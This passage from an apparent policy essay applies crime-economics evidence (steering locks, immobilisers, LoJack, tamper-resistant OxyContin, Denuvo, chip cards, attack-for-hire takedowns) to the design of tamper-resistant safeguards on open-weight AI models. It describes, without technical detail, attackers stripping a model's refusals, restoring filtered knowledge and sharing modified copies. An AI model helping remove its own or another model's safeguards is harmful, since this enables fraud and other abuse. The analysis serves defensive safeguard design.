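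The average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as the one for attempted trespass, the least serious crime in the ranking. This is weak evidence for the theory, because people who believe that worse crimes deserve more punishment would also want such a difference. The model makes the more distinctive prediction that sentences will be longer where the maximum punishment is higher and where catching criminals is cheaper. Crinò and colleagues used whether a state had the death penalty as a measure of the maximum punishment, and police wages as a measure of the cost of catching criminals.

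Sentences for the same type of crime were at least 19% longer in states with the death penalty, which added about 2.4 years for the average prisoner. Sentences were also about 8% longer where police wages were one standard deviation (a typical difference) lower. Both relationships were stronger for more serious crimes and in states with more income inequality, which was taken as a sign that some people had much more to gain from crime than others.

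These are correlations, and a state that keeps the death penalty may be harsher towards all criminals. The study also tests how lawmakers and courts behave. It doesn't show whether a thief steals less when penalties rise with the amount stolen, which is the question that matters for safeguards.

*Evidence of Marginal Deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examines Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. It finds that deaths in kidnappings became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which narrowed the gap between that penalty and the one for murder. The trend later reversed. The theory predicts the initial increase, but there is another possible explanation. If the heavier penalty mainly discouraged less violent kidnappers, a larger share of the remaining kidnappings would end in death even if no kidnapper had become more willing to kill.

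### One price for every harm

Nobody has tested marginal deterrence on AI safeguards, so applying it to them relies on theory. Tampering can remove a model's refusals in general. If the same work unlocks help with insulting messages, fraud and malicious software, the safeguard gives an attacker who has done that work no reason to stop at insulting messages.

Suppose a criminal has time for one project. After all costs except tampering, scam letters would earn $3,000 and extortion software would earn $5,000.

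| Cost of tampering | Payoff from scam letters | Payoff from extortion | Criminal's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for everything | $2,800 | $4,800 | Extortion |
| $3,500 for everything | −$500 | $1,500 | Extortion |
| $200 for letters, $2,500 for extortion | $2,800 | $2,500 | Scam letters |

A single price reduces both payoffs equally, so it can't change which project is more profitable. Raising it to $3,500 deters people who can only write scam letters, but a criminal capable of extortion carries on. A lower price of $2,500 on extortion alone makes this criminal switch to the letters. A criminal with time for both would do both at that price, and only a price above $5,000 would stop the extortion.

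To make the worst harms require extra effort, a developer needs safeguards that an attacker must defeat separately for each domain. Filtering the training data is the clearest example, since a fraudster doesn't need to teach a filtered model the weapons-related biology it lacks.

Tampering may not stay harder for some kinds of help than for others. An attacker who has learned to retrain a model in one domain will find the next one easier, and once someone publishes a copy with the missing knowledge restored, nobody else has to do the extra work. Making one kind of help harder to obtain also does no further good beyond the point at which the attacker would switch away from it. In hacking, attack and defence draw on much the same skills, so setting a separate level of difficulty may not be feasible at all.

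Mookherjee and Png's result about minor acts suggests an easier measure, which is to allow some mild requests. If a model refuses to write adult fiction or crude jokes, people who want only those things have a reason to strip out all its refusals, and some will post the modified model for anyone to use. Allowing such requests would give them less reason to tamper, but it would also let everyone misuse the model mildly without tampering, which is the conflict Polinsky and Shavell describe. The trade-off looks best for content that annoys people and worst for things like fraud, where even the lesser harm has victims.

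### Effort instead of punishment

Stigler writes mostly about deterrence by punishment, in which offenders hold back because they fear what will happen if they get caught. Deterrence by denial works by making the act too difficult or too likely to fail. Stigler's theory also allows for denial. He observes that Fort Knox is harder to enter than a liquor store, and that a government can make counterfeiting more expensive by printing more complicated banknotes.

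Tamper resistance is almost entirely denial. Tampering on a private computer usually goes unnoticed, so its price is the effort it takes. Stigler's basic condition survives this change. With effort in place of expected punishment, it becomes

rise in cost of tampering ≥ rise in gain from the worse act

and a flat price fails it whenever the worse act pays more. Shavell's case for equal penalties doesn't rescue the flat price, because it relies on the state being able to catch the worst offenders more often. When nobody is catching anyone, the effort itself has to be greater for the worse act.

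Other conclusions don't carry over to tampering. A state can replace a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine with a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine and save on police, but a developer can't make a similar trade, because every attacker bears the full effort of tampering. Stigler also points out that the chance of getting caught at least once grows with the number of offences, so a 5% chance per offence becomes about 40% after ten. An attacker only has to tamper with a model once, however many crimes follow, so the effort does nothing to discourage a long series of them.

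However, making tampering harder avoids one danger of punishment. Friehe and Miceli's kidnapper kills to avoid a future penalty. An attacker who has finished tampering can't recover the effort by doing something worse, so requiring more effort for mild misuse doesn't push anyone towards severe misuse the way a harsh kidnapping law can.

Denial also burdens innocent users. A filtered model lacks the same knowledge whether a biologist or a would-be poisoner downloads it. This is a reason, separate from marginal deterrence, to limit the expensive safeguards to a few of the most dangerous domains.

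The law still punishes what attackers do with an altered model, and it usually punishes extortion more severely than a few scam letters. An attacker who expects to get caught therefore risks a heavier punishment for the greater harm, even when the safeguard is equally hard to remove for either crime. This difference in expected punishment is smallest for people who think the police will never find them, such as criminals working from a country that ignores crimes against foreigners.

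### Attackers who want one particular thing

The main objection is that many attackers aren't choosing between greater and lesser harms. Someone who wants fake nude pictures of a former partner isn't weighing that against ransomware, and a terrorist who wants to kill thousands of people won't settle for fraud because it is easier. Katyal accepts a version of this objection, saying that the theory of substitution does not apply when the benefits of two crimes are too different to measure on a common scale. Making the specific harm these attackers want harder to cause may stop them, but how hard it is to cause other harms doesn't affect their decision.

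The theory fits people who want money much better, since money gives them a common measure for comparing crimes. For this reason, Katyal expects more switching among drug dealers than among users. He cites a newspaper report that New York's Mafia families moved from extortion and bid-rigging into white-collar crime when prosecutors made those rackets harder to run. A fraud ring with an altered model could similarly move from scam letters to identity theft or extortion, depending on what each costs and earns.

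Opportunists may also choose between greater and lesser harms, though for a different reason. Someone who removes a model's safeguards out of curiosity has no fixed plan and may try whatever the model will now help with. If the model still lacks the most dangerous abilities, they will probably stop there, because going further would take weeks of work towards something they never set out to do.

Few profit-seekers or opportunists move on to biological weapons, which are hard to make money from. Requiring separate effort to unlock a model's help with such weapons therefore protects people mainly by denying it to the few who want it from the start. Marginal deterrence matters more for harms of intermediate severity, for instance when a gang that already writes scam letters is deciding whether to attack a hospital's computers.

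## Natural experiments: car theft, protected places and aircraft hijacking

When a target becomes harder to attack, we can predict from theory that some attackers will give up and others will switch targets, but not how many will do each. Governments and companies have often protected one target and left similar ones as they were. Researchers can treat some of these cases as natural experiments, in which a law or a business decision determines which targets are protected. They can then compare what happened to the protected and unprotected targets.

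Car theft provides the best evidence. Owners usually report a stolen car, and the records often show its model and age, so researchers can see which cars thieves turned to when others became harder to steal.

### Steering locks

A steering lock holds the wheel still when the key is out of the ignition. A thief may be able to start the engine without the key, but can't steer the car.

West Germany was the first country to require anti-theft devices in cars, and its manufacturers all chose the steering lock. New cars and motorcycles needed one from July 1961, and those already on the road needed one by the end of June 1962. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994), which compares three countries that introduced the locks, reports that West German police recorded 20% fewer motor vehicle thefts in 1963 than in 1960. Thefts per vehicle kept falling for several years.

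A 1976 British report mistakenly put the fall in German car thefts at 63%. It compared police figures for 1960 that included motorcycles with figures for 1963 that excluded them. The police didn't count cars separately before 1963, so nobody knows how much car theft alone fell at first.

Some German thieves may have turned to mopeds and motorcycles. By 1980 these made up 70% of vehicle thefts. The slowest mopeds weren't required to have a lock, and a thief can push away a locked motorcycle by lifting its front wheel. But the increase took almost two decades. That seems slow for a reaction to a law that covered every car by 1962, so other causes probably contributed.

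Moped and motorcycle thefts then fell steeply in the 1980s, after West Germany introduced helmet legislation. This is probably because people who steal a moped on impulse rarely have a helmet with them, and riding without one attracts the police. Thieves did not go back to cars. Webb takes this as support for the idea that protecting every car at once had destroyed a culture of car theft among young people, though a simpler explanation is that the cars still had their locks.

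Britain introduced the locks more gradually. Manufacturers agreed to fit them to all new cars by January 1971, but older cars and motorcycles stayed as they were. Vehicle thefts were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980), in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, used a sample of thefts from London's Metropolitan Police District to study whether the locks had reduced theft or just moved it. According to figures Webb quotes from an earlier report on the research, new cars made up 20.9% of stolen vehicles in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973. Over the same years, the risk to older cars nearly doubled.

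Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since car theft was rising. But a general rise would not explain why the risk of theft fell so much for new cars while it rose for older ones. In 1973 only 37% of London's cars had steering locks, so a thief who came across a car with one could easily find another without.

The British figures improved as older cars were scrapped. The rate of vehicle theft rose by only about a fifth between 1980 and 1990, from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles, while thefts from vehicles doubled. Some thieves may have started taking radios instead of cars, but cars also had better radios by then, and victims had become more likely to report thefts from vehicles.

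The locks seem to have worked best against casual thieves. Joyriders usually abandon a car after using it, whereas professionals sell it or break it up for parts. A growing share of Britain's stolen cars was never recovered, which suggests that professionals committed more of the thefts or that more owners were defrauding their insurers.

The American evidence is harder to interpret. In autumn 1974, cars with steering locks were nearly 58% of cars on the road but only 45% of those stolen, so a car with a lock was about 40% less likely to be stolen than one without. However, Webb points out that older cars, which were less likely to have locks, tend to belong to poorer people, who are more likely to park on the street in high-crime areas. Thieves might therefore have preferred older cars even if newer ones had no locks.

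### Engine immobilisers

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that prevents a car from starting without the right key. It stops hot-wiring, which had been a common way to steal cars. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, while most older cars had none.

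van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, studied thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. They compared cars built before and after the immobiliser became standard in each model, and allowed for the car's age and the general trend in theft. This is a stronger design than a comparison of national totals, because the year a car was built, and not its risk of theft, determined whether it had the device.

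Thieves stole cars with immobilisers about half as often as comparable cars without them, partly because they turned to the older cars that lacked the device. Compared with unprotected cars before the change, the theft rate was about 37% lower for cars with the device and about 30% higher for those still without it. The working paper gives these figures as 46% and 26% because it treats log differences as percentages, which exaggerates large falls and understates rises. The version published later, *The engine immobiliser*, estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40% after allowing for displacement.

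The estimate for older cars is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from almost no increase in their theft rate to an increase of about two-thirds.

The effect also depended on the type of car. In the two cheapest classes, immobilisers cut theft by about half. For executive cars the estimated reduction was 15%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Police investigators likewise said the device mostly stopped people who wanted a car for a joyride or a trip home after a night out. A professional thief could take the keys from the owner's house or a jacket in a restaurant, or haul the car away on a truck.

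Thieves took about ten years to learn to bypass the immobiliser by reprogramming the car's electronics. The study ends in 2008, around that time, so it provides little evidence of how well the device worked afterwards. The only other crime it examined was motorcycle theft, which had been falling since at least 1995. Thieves who moved into burglary or fraud would not show up in the results.

Unprotected cars disappear slowly, because replacing nearly every car on the road takes about 25 years, according to van Ours and Vollaard. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues compared countries where immobilisers became standard at different speeds. According to a summary by Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, they found that immobilisers had little effect on car crime at first, because thieves switched to older cars, but that car crime fell sharply once most cars had the device.

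### Trackers that thieves could and couldn't avoid

LoJack is a radio transmitter the size of a deck of cards, hidden in a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, someone switches the transmitter on remotely and the police follow its signal. The device does not stop a thief from driving the car away.

Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has LoJack. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) examines car theft in the United States as LoJack spread to new areas from 1986 onwards. Theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, while other crimes changed little. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. In central cities, every three LoJacks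 prevented about one theft a year.

The device had this effect even though few cars had it. Five years after LoJack reached an area, only about 2% of cars there carried one, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides. But a thief who steals 50 cars in such an area has about a 64% chance of taking at least one with a tracker. That car can lead the police to a workshop where a gang breaks up stolen cars for parts. In Los Angeles, LoJack helped the police close 53 of these workshops.

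LoJack probably didn't cause all of the fall in car theft in each city. Crime rates were changing quickly at the time, and cities that worked with LoJack may also have been fighting theft in other ways.

Thieves in Mexico had much better information. Beginning in 2001, Ford had LoJack installed free in some new models, but only in four states. Its dealers advertised the programme heavily, so thieves could find out which models to avoid and where. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compares theft before and after the programme began, using insurers' records from 1999 to 2004.

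Thefts of the Fords with trackers fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. But thefts of the same models rose by 52% in states outside the programme, or about 22 a year, so thieves made up 18% of the drop by stealing in other states. Most of these extra thefts were in nearby states. Thefts of these models rose by 156% in the third of outside states closest to those in the programme. The estimates for more distant states were smaller and could have been due to chance.

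Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other car models, perhaps because many thieves were supplying the market for parts and needed particular ones. This result is uncertain because the four states had so many cars of other models that even a small change in their theft rate would mean many thefts. Thefts of these models fell by an estimated 298 a year, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 760 to a rise of about 165. A rise of about 165 would more than cancel the 119 thefts prevented. The records also cover only insured cars.

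LoJack affected theft differently in the two countries because Mexican thieves could tell in advance which cars had it. They could avoid it by stealing the same Ford model in a neighboring state. American thieves in a city with LoJack could not tell which cars had it, so they could reduce their risk only by stealing fewer cars or leaving the area. The American trackers therefore also protected owners who had never bought one, and buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit.

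Two details from the other results fit this explanation. After the first year, Mexican owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell which cars still had it, and the reduction in theft fell only from 51% in the first year to 44% in the second. In the Netherlands, the last cars built without immobilisers had a lower theft rate than older unprotected cars, possibly because they looked like the protected ones.

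However, hidden protection deters attacks on other targets only if running into it has serious consequences. A thief who discovers a steering lock too late loses a minute and can try the next car, but one who discovers a tracker too late may go to prison.

### The pooled record

Criminologists have checked for displacement in many other settings, such as streets with new lighting or extra police patrols. They have also looked for the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls beyond the protected targets too. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder or riskier in a particular situation. Most of the evaluations looked for displacement in several ways, for a total of more than 570 checks. The figures in the table come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

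| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Diffusion is more common than displacement only when researchers look at nearby places. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. People often cite the bottom row to show that the two are equally common, but it is too optimistic a guide to what attackers will do, because those who switch from one AI model to another are changing their target or method.

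Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, offer two reasons why the benefits of crime prevention spread beyond its target. Offenders may be unsure how far the extra risk extends, or may wrongly conclude that crime is no longer worth the effort. Both seem more likely with places than with software, because a burglar may not know where a police operation ends, while someone who downloads a model knows exactly which model they have.

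These percentages show how often evaluations found displacement, but they don't measure how much crime moved. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented, and on average those projects still reduced crime overall. The standard of evidence for each check was also low, because two reviewers recorded only whether the results were "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the percentages only as a general guide.

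Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covers 43 studies of projects in larger areas and finds that displacement was uncommon. A review summary from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that crime moved to other places in 28 studies. Half of these involved surveillance, mainly police patrols, but locks and gates sometimes moved crime too. CREST considers diffusion more likely than displacement.

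### Why displacement is easy to miss

Displaced crime usually spreads out, which makes it hard to detect. Suppose a project cuts a district's burglaries from the usual 400 a year to 300, but burglars commit 50 more in the surrounding area instead. If that area normally has 5,000 a year, chance alone will often change its total by 70 or more. Researchers would easily notice the fall of 100 in the district but would probably miss the extra 50 outside it.

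Displacement can also make a project look more successful than it is. Suppose thefts in a protected area fall from 100 to 80 because 20 of them move next door, where thefts rise from 100 to 120. A researcher who uses the neighbouring area as a comparison will conclude that the project prevented 40 thefts, when it prevented none. For this reason, Gonzalez-Navarro compared theft in Mexico mainly with earlier years instead of with the states outside the programme. That avoids the bias but makes it harder to rule out other changes at the same time as the cause.

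Evaluations can miss offenders who change where they operate or what crimes they commit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing mentions offenders who move to jurisdictions whose records researchers can't get, or who take up crimes that victims seldom report or the police seldom detect, such as internet fraud. Many evaluations also end too soon to detect offenders who need time to learn a new method.

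Researchers could learn more by asking offenders, but they rarely do. In a study Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. These answers may not match what burglars do, and those who gave up for the day had not necessarily given up burglary.

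### Metal detectors and hijackings

Most car thieves want money or a free ride, so terrorists are a better test of what determined attackers do. In January 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers for weapons, and other countries also introduced metal detectors.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed different kinds of international terrorist attack between 1968 and 1988 together, to see whether one became more common as another declined. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Enders and Sandler also found that after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell but assassinations increased.

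This evidence is weaker than the evidence on car theft. Screening spread to airports around the world, which left no good comparison group, and terrorists may have taken more hostages on the ground for political reasons rather than because of screening. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. Cuba had been a favourite destination for hijackers, so the agreement may explain part of the fall in hijackings.

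*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) separates terrorists from other hijackers, many of whom wanted a ransom or a way to reach Cuba. The security measures it examines significantly reduced only the hijackings by non-terrorists. This complicates Enders and Sandler's explanation, because terrorists who kept trying to hijack aircraft had not simply switched to something else. The two studies used different data and methods, so they don't settle whether terrorists switched or persisted, but neither gives much reason to think they gave up.

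### From cars to models

Car thieves switched most readily when a close substitute was available, such as an older car on the same street or the same Ford in the next state. For many uses of AI, another model is an even closer substitute. An attacker who abandons one open-weight model can download another the same day, whereas a Mexican thief had to travel to another state and find a buyer there. The 18% displacement in Mexico therefore probably underestimates displacement among attackers who can use an older or rival model. It may be more realistic for attackers who need the newest model.

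Hardening new models while leaving existing ones unprotected resembles Britain's approach of fitting steering locks only to new cars. In Britain, the supply of easy targets shrank as old cars wore out. Old models stay available, but they fall behind newer ones, so if every developer made new models tamper-resistant, the unprotected ones would gradually become less useful for work that needs the latest abilities. One developer can't produce this effect alone, just as one manufacturer's steering locks would not have protected other manufacturers' cars.

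Tamper resistance also works more like a steering lock than a hidden tracker, because an attacker who fails loses only time and computing power. Even if a developer keeps the safeguard's design secret, the attacker can find out how strong it is by trying to remove it. Monitoring a hosted model is more like LoJack, because users don't know which requests will draw attention and may lose their accounts or face the police if they guess wrong.

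Whether offenders stop or move elsewhere also depends on why they offend. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects offenders to look for new opportunities if they are career criminals, steal to pay for drugs or otherwise want money, and it expects casual offenders to stop. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, for instance, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had taken up mainly because it was easy money. If tampering with open models became harder, curious users would probably stop, while fraud rings would probably look for other opportunities.

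The comparison with cars fails most seriously after an attacker succeeds, because someone who tampers with a model can share copies of it. A thief who defeats an immobiliser gets one car, and the next thief has to defeat another. Even after criminals learned to reprogram cars' electronics, each theft still required equipment, skill and a visit to the car. A device that stops nine out of ten thieves therefore greatly reduces car theft, but a safeguard that stops nine out of ten attackers may leave a popular model as available for misuse as before.

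## Natural experiments: tamper-resistant pills, copy protection, payment cards and attacks for hire

An attacker who tampers with an open model already has a copy of it, unlike a car thief, who wants someone else's property. Painkillers and computer games are closer to open models in this respect, because their makers have tried to prevent misuse of products people already have. Bank cards and websites that sell online attacks are less similar, but there are good figures on what offenders did after one route became harder.

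### A pill that was harder to crush

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in the United States in 1996. Each pill contains 12 hours' worth of oxycodone and releases it slowly. People who wanted a quick high crushed the pill and snorted or injected the powder, which delivered the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that was much harder to crush or dissolve. The price stayed the same, and the new pill worked as before for patients who swallowed it whole.

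Some users found ways around the barrier, but most measures of misuse fell. In a national survey, the number of people who reported misusing OxyContin dropped by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

The whole country got the new pill at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compares states where misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in high-misuse states such as Rhode Island.

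They did. Before 2010, heroin deaths had almost no relation to OxyContin misuse. From 2011 they rose faster in the states where misuse had been higher. For each percentage point by which misuse fell, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths a year per 100,000 people. (A full percentage point is a very large fall, since only about 0.6% of Americans had misused the drug.)

Heroin deaths per person doubled nationally between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that they would have risen by only 21% without the new pill, which would mean the pill caused up to 80% of the increase. The 80% figure is less certain than the difference between states because it relies on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

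Other explanations fit less well. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, though it should have if broader opioid policies were responsible. The result also held when Florida was excluded, which around the same time was closing clinics that sold opioids freely.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as the possible turning point for oxycodone prescriptions and for heroin deaths, and kept the month that best fitted each trend. Prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths started to climb in September.

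They also sorted the states into four groups by how much oxycodone pharmacies and hospitals had received and how many people had died from heroin, which they took as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. In states with plenty of both drugs, the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids kept growing after 2010 without slowing. In the other three groups it grew more slowly, most clearly where people had used a lot of oxycodone but heroin was scarce. Because every state got the same pill, these differences are unusually direct evidence that how well a tamper barrier works depends on the next-best alternative.

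Nationally, Evans and colleagues could not rule out that one extra heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. Their data are compatible with this one-for-one replacement but don't establish it, although their abstract presents it as a finding. Alpert and colleagues also found no fall in total overdose deaths, but their estimates are too noisy to exclude a modest one.

### How misuse can fall while deaths do not

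A barrier can make many people give up and still save no lives if the rest move to something more dangerous. Deaths fall only if

share who switch × death rate with the substitute < death rate with the original

Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of people who take painkillers recreationally die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. Among 1,000 painkiller users, that is 1.5 deaths a year. If a barrier led 700 of them to quit and 300 to switch to heroin, there would still be 1.5 deaths a year. If only 100 switched and the rest quit, there would be 0.5. But if heroin also became twice as deadly, 150 people switching would be enough to bring the total back to 1.5.

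These averages are crude, because people who crush and inject pills run a higher risk than people who swallow an extra one and are probably also more likely to try heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, in which 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs. Of those, 70% had moved to heroin, or about 23% of the sample. Only 3% of the sample said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether. But people in treatment are heavier users than most, and Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing painkillers or heroin probably fell.

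The barrier also did not stop people from swallowing too many pills. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence presented to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2020 that people were snorting and injecting OxyContin less but swallowing it more. In Canada, where officials considered making tamper-resistant pills compulsory, most opioid-related deaths did not involve crushing, snorting or injecting pills, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (2025), so uncrushable pills would not have prevented those deaths.

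### Later deaths and a dispute about where users went

Alpert hoped the new pill would eventually reduce deaths because fewer people would start misusing opioids, according to an American Economic Association article. Powell and Pacula extended the comparison of states to 2017 in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2020) and found little sign of this. The number of people entering treatment for opioid use for the first time did not fall in the states most exposed to the change.

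Instead, overdose deaths of several kinds rose faster in those states. Deaths involving fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, began to climb in 2013. Cocaine deaths followed, mostly where fentanyl was also present. Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, which would mean it more than doubled the death rate. They argue that people who lost a legally made drug turned to illegal dealers, and that the larger market encouraged suppliers to bring in a cheaper, stronger drug.

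The 2017 figure is much less reliable than the 2013 figure. Other differences between states had more time to affect the result by 2017. The estimate also implies that overdose deaths would have declined gradually without the new pill, and Powell and Pacula concede that this may come from extrapolating too far.

Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute the link to heroin. They used records of every oxycodone pill sold between 2006 and 2014. OxyContin was only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest were generic pills that people could still crush. In cities where OxyContin misuse had been common, higher sales of generic oxycodone offset about 68% of the fall in OxyContin sales.

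Zhang and Guth found that heroin deaths later rose where people had used a lot of generic oxycodone, but not where they had used a lot of OxyContin. When they left out generic oxycodone, they got the same result as the earlier studies. They conclude that the new pill had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or from opioids in general.

Lundstrom and colleagues reach a similar view from 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia. The timing of the shift from prescription to illegal opioids matched the fall in overall pill shipments, which began there in the third quarter of 2011, more closely than it matched the arrival of the new OxyContin a year earlier. The study covers one rural state, and a closer match in timing does not establish a cause. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (2022) notes that some researchers think the move to heroin began before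 2010.

The sharp turn in national heroin deaths in September 2010 favours the original account, while the sales records are the best evidence of what replaced the pills. Both accounts could be partly right. Generic pills made up for about two-thirds of the lost sales in the cities with most misuse, but heroin is so dangerous that deaths could have risen considerably even if only a minority of users switched to it. The estimate of how much harm the new pill did depends heavily on which account is right, but neither side finds that the pill reduced overdose deaths overall.

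The most recent study, Zhao and Sun's *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* (2026), links the new pill to more drug arrests and more vehicle theft. It examined eight outcomes, however, so one or two apparent effects could be due to chance.

### Games that stay protected until someone breaks them

Denuvo is software that publishers add to computer games to stop people from playing copies they haven't paid for. Removing it takes rare skill, but once one person has "cracked" a game and posted the unprotected copy, anyone can download it.

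William Volckmann studied what this costs publishers in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*. The study covered 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Some were cracked within days and others much later. Volckmann treats the timing as close to random and compares the sales of cracked games with those of uncracked games of the same age. heise online's *Games* reports that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked sooner. Crackers could still have favoured certain games for reasons that also affected sales.

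A game cracked in its first week lost about 20% of its revenue, and one cracked after six weeks lost about 5%, according to a study by Volckmann described in Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After 12 weeks, most games earn so little that a crack makes almost no difference. Accounts of the study give an average loss of 15% to 20%. Steam doesn't publish sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of user reviews and players.

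Denuvo can therefore be worth buying even if crackers eventually break it. A publisher gets nearly all the benefit of permanent protection if Denuvo lasts 12 weeks, but very little if it lasts only one.

The revenue figures capture only one response to the protection. Some people who can't get a free copy buy the game. Others play a different pirated game or wait for the crack, and sales figures don't count either group. The 20% therefore measures how much money protection brings in, not how many people stop pirating games.

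### Chips in payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a bank card holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment and is much harder to copy. British shops began to require a chip card and a PIN in February 2006. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from *Fraud: The Facts*, an annual report by the card industry's trade body.

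| Losses on British cards | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 99 | 170 | 36 |
| Payments without the card present | 151 | 213 | 328 | 221 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 427 | 610 | 341 |

Fraud in British shops fell by two-thirds between 2004 and 2006. But the new chip cards still had a magnetic stripe so they would work in countries without chip readers. Criminals copied the stripes and used the duplicates there. Losses abroad rose from £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008, which is why counterfeit fraud was higher in 2008 than before the change. It then fell steeply as other countries adopted chips and banks got better at spotting suspicious payments.

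Counterfeiters may also have switched to fraud without the card present, mostly online and by telephone, but the growth of online shopping could explain the entire rise in this type of fraud. Between 2000 and 2008 it grew by 350%, while online shopping grew almost twelvefold, from £3.5 billion to £41.2 billion. After 2008 the losses fell by a third in three years, even though online shopping continued to grow. By then banks and retailers had added checks to online payments, which made this type of fraud harder too.

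The American figures are stronger evidence of substitution. In October 2015 the card companies made shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that fraud on in-person payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

Online sales grew by about 15% that year, according to the Census Bureau. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $3.91 billion. The actual figure was $660 million higher, and that excess equals about 85% of the fall in in-person fraud. This only roughly indicates how much fraud moved, because remote fraud may already have been growing faster than sales, and the comparison covers only one year. Still, total losses rose in the first full year after the change.

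### Websites that sell attacks

Attack-for-hire websites charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a target, such as a rival gamer's internet connection, with so much traffic that it stops working. Customers need no technical skill. Police have repeatedly seized these sites, and researchers can count attacks before and after each seizure.

*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, used five years of attack records to study the effects of action against attack-for-hire sites. Attacks fell only briefly when the police took down a single site, but broader action reduced them for longer. After Hack Forums, a popular meeting place for hackers, closed the section where these sites advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. After the FBI seized 15 sites and prosecutors charged three people in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

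*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger international operation. In December 2022 the police seized about 50 web addresses. Over half of the sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, and the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 made little difference.

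The sites that returned had lost most of their visitors, but the number of attacks recovered. Many customers had therefore probably moved to other sites, although fewer customers making more attacks would produce the same pattern. Some operators quit, and discussions on underground forums suggested that users felt less safe. But customers could buy an attack elsewhere in a few minutes, and this seems to have mattered more to most of them than the threat of prosecution.

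### How closely each case resembles an open model

| Product or service | Nearest substitute | Harm done by the substitute | How long the protection worked |
|---|---|---|---|
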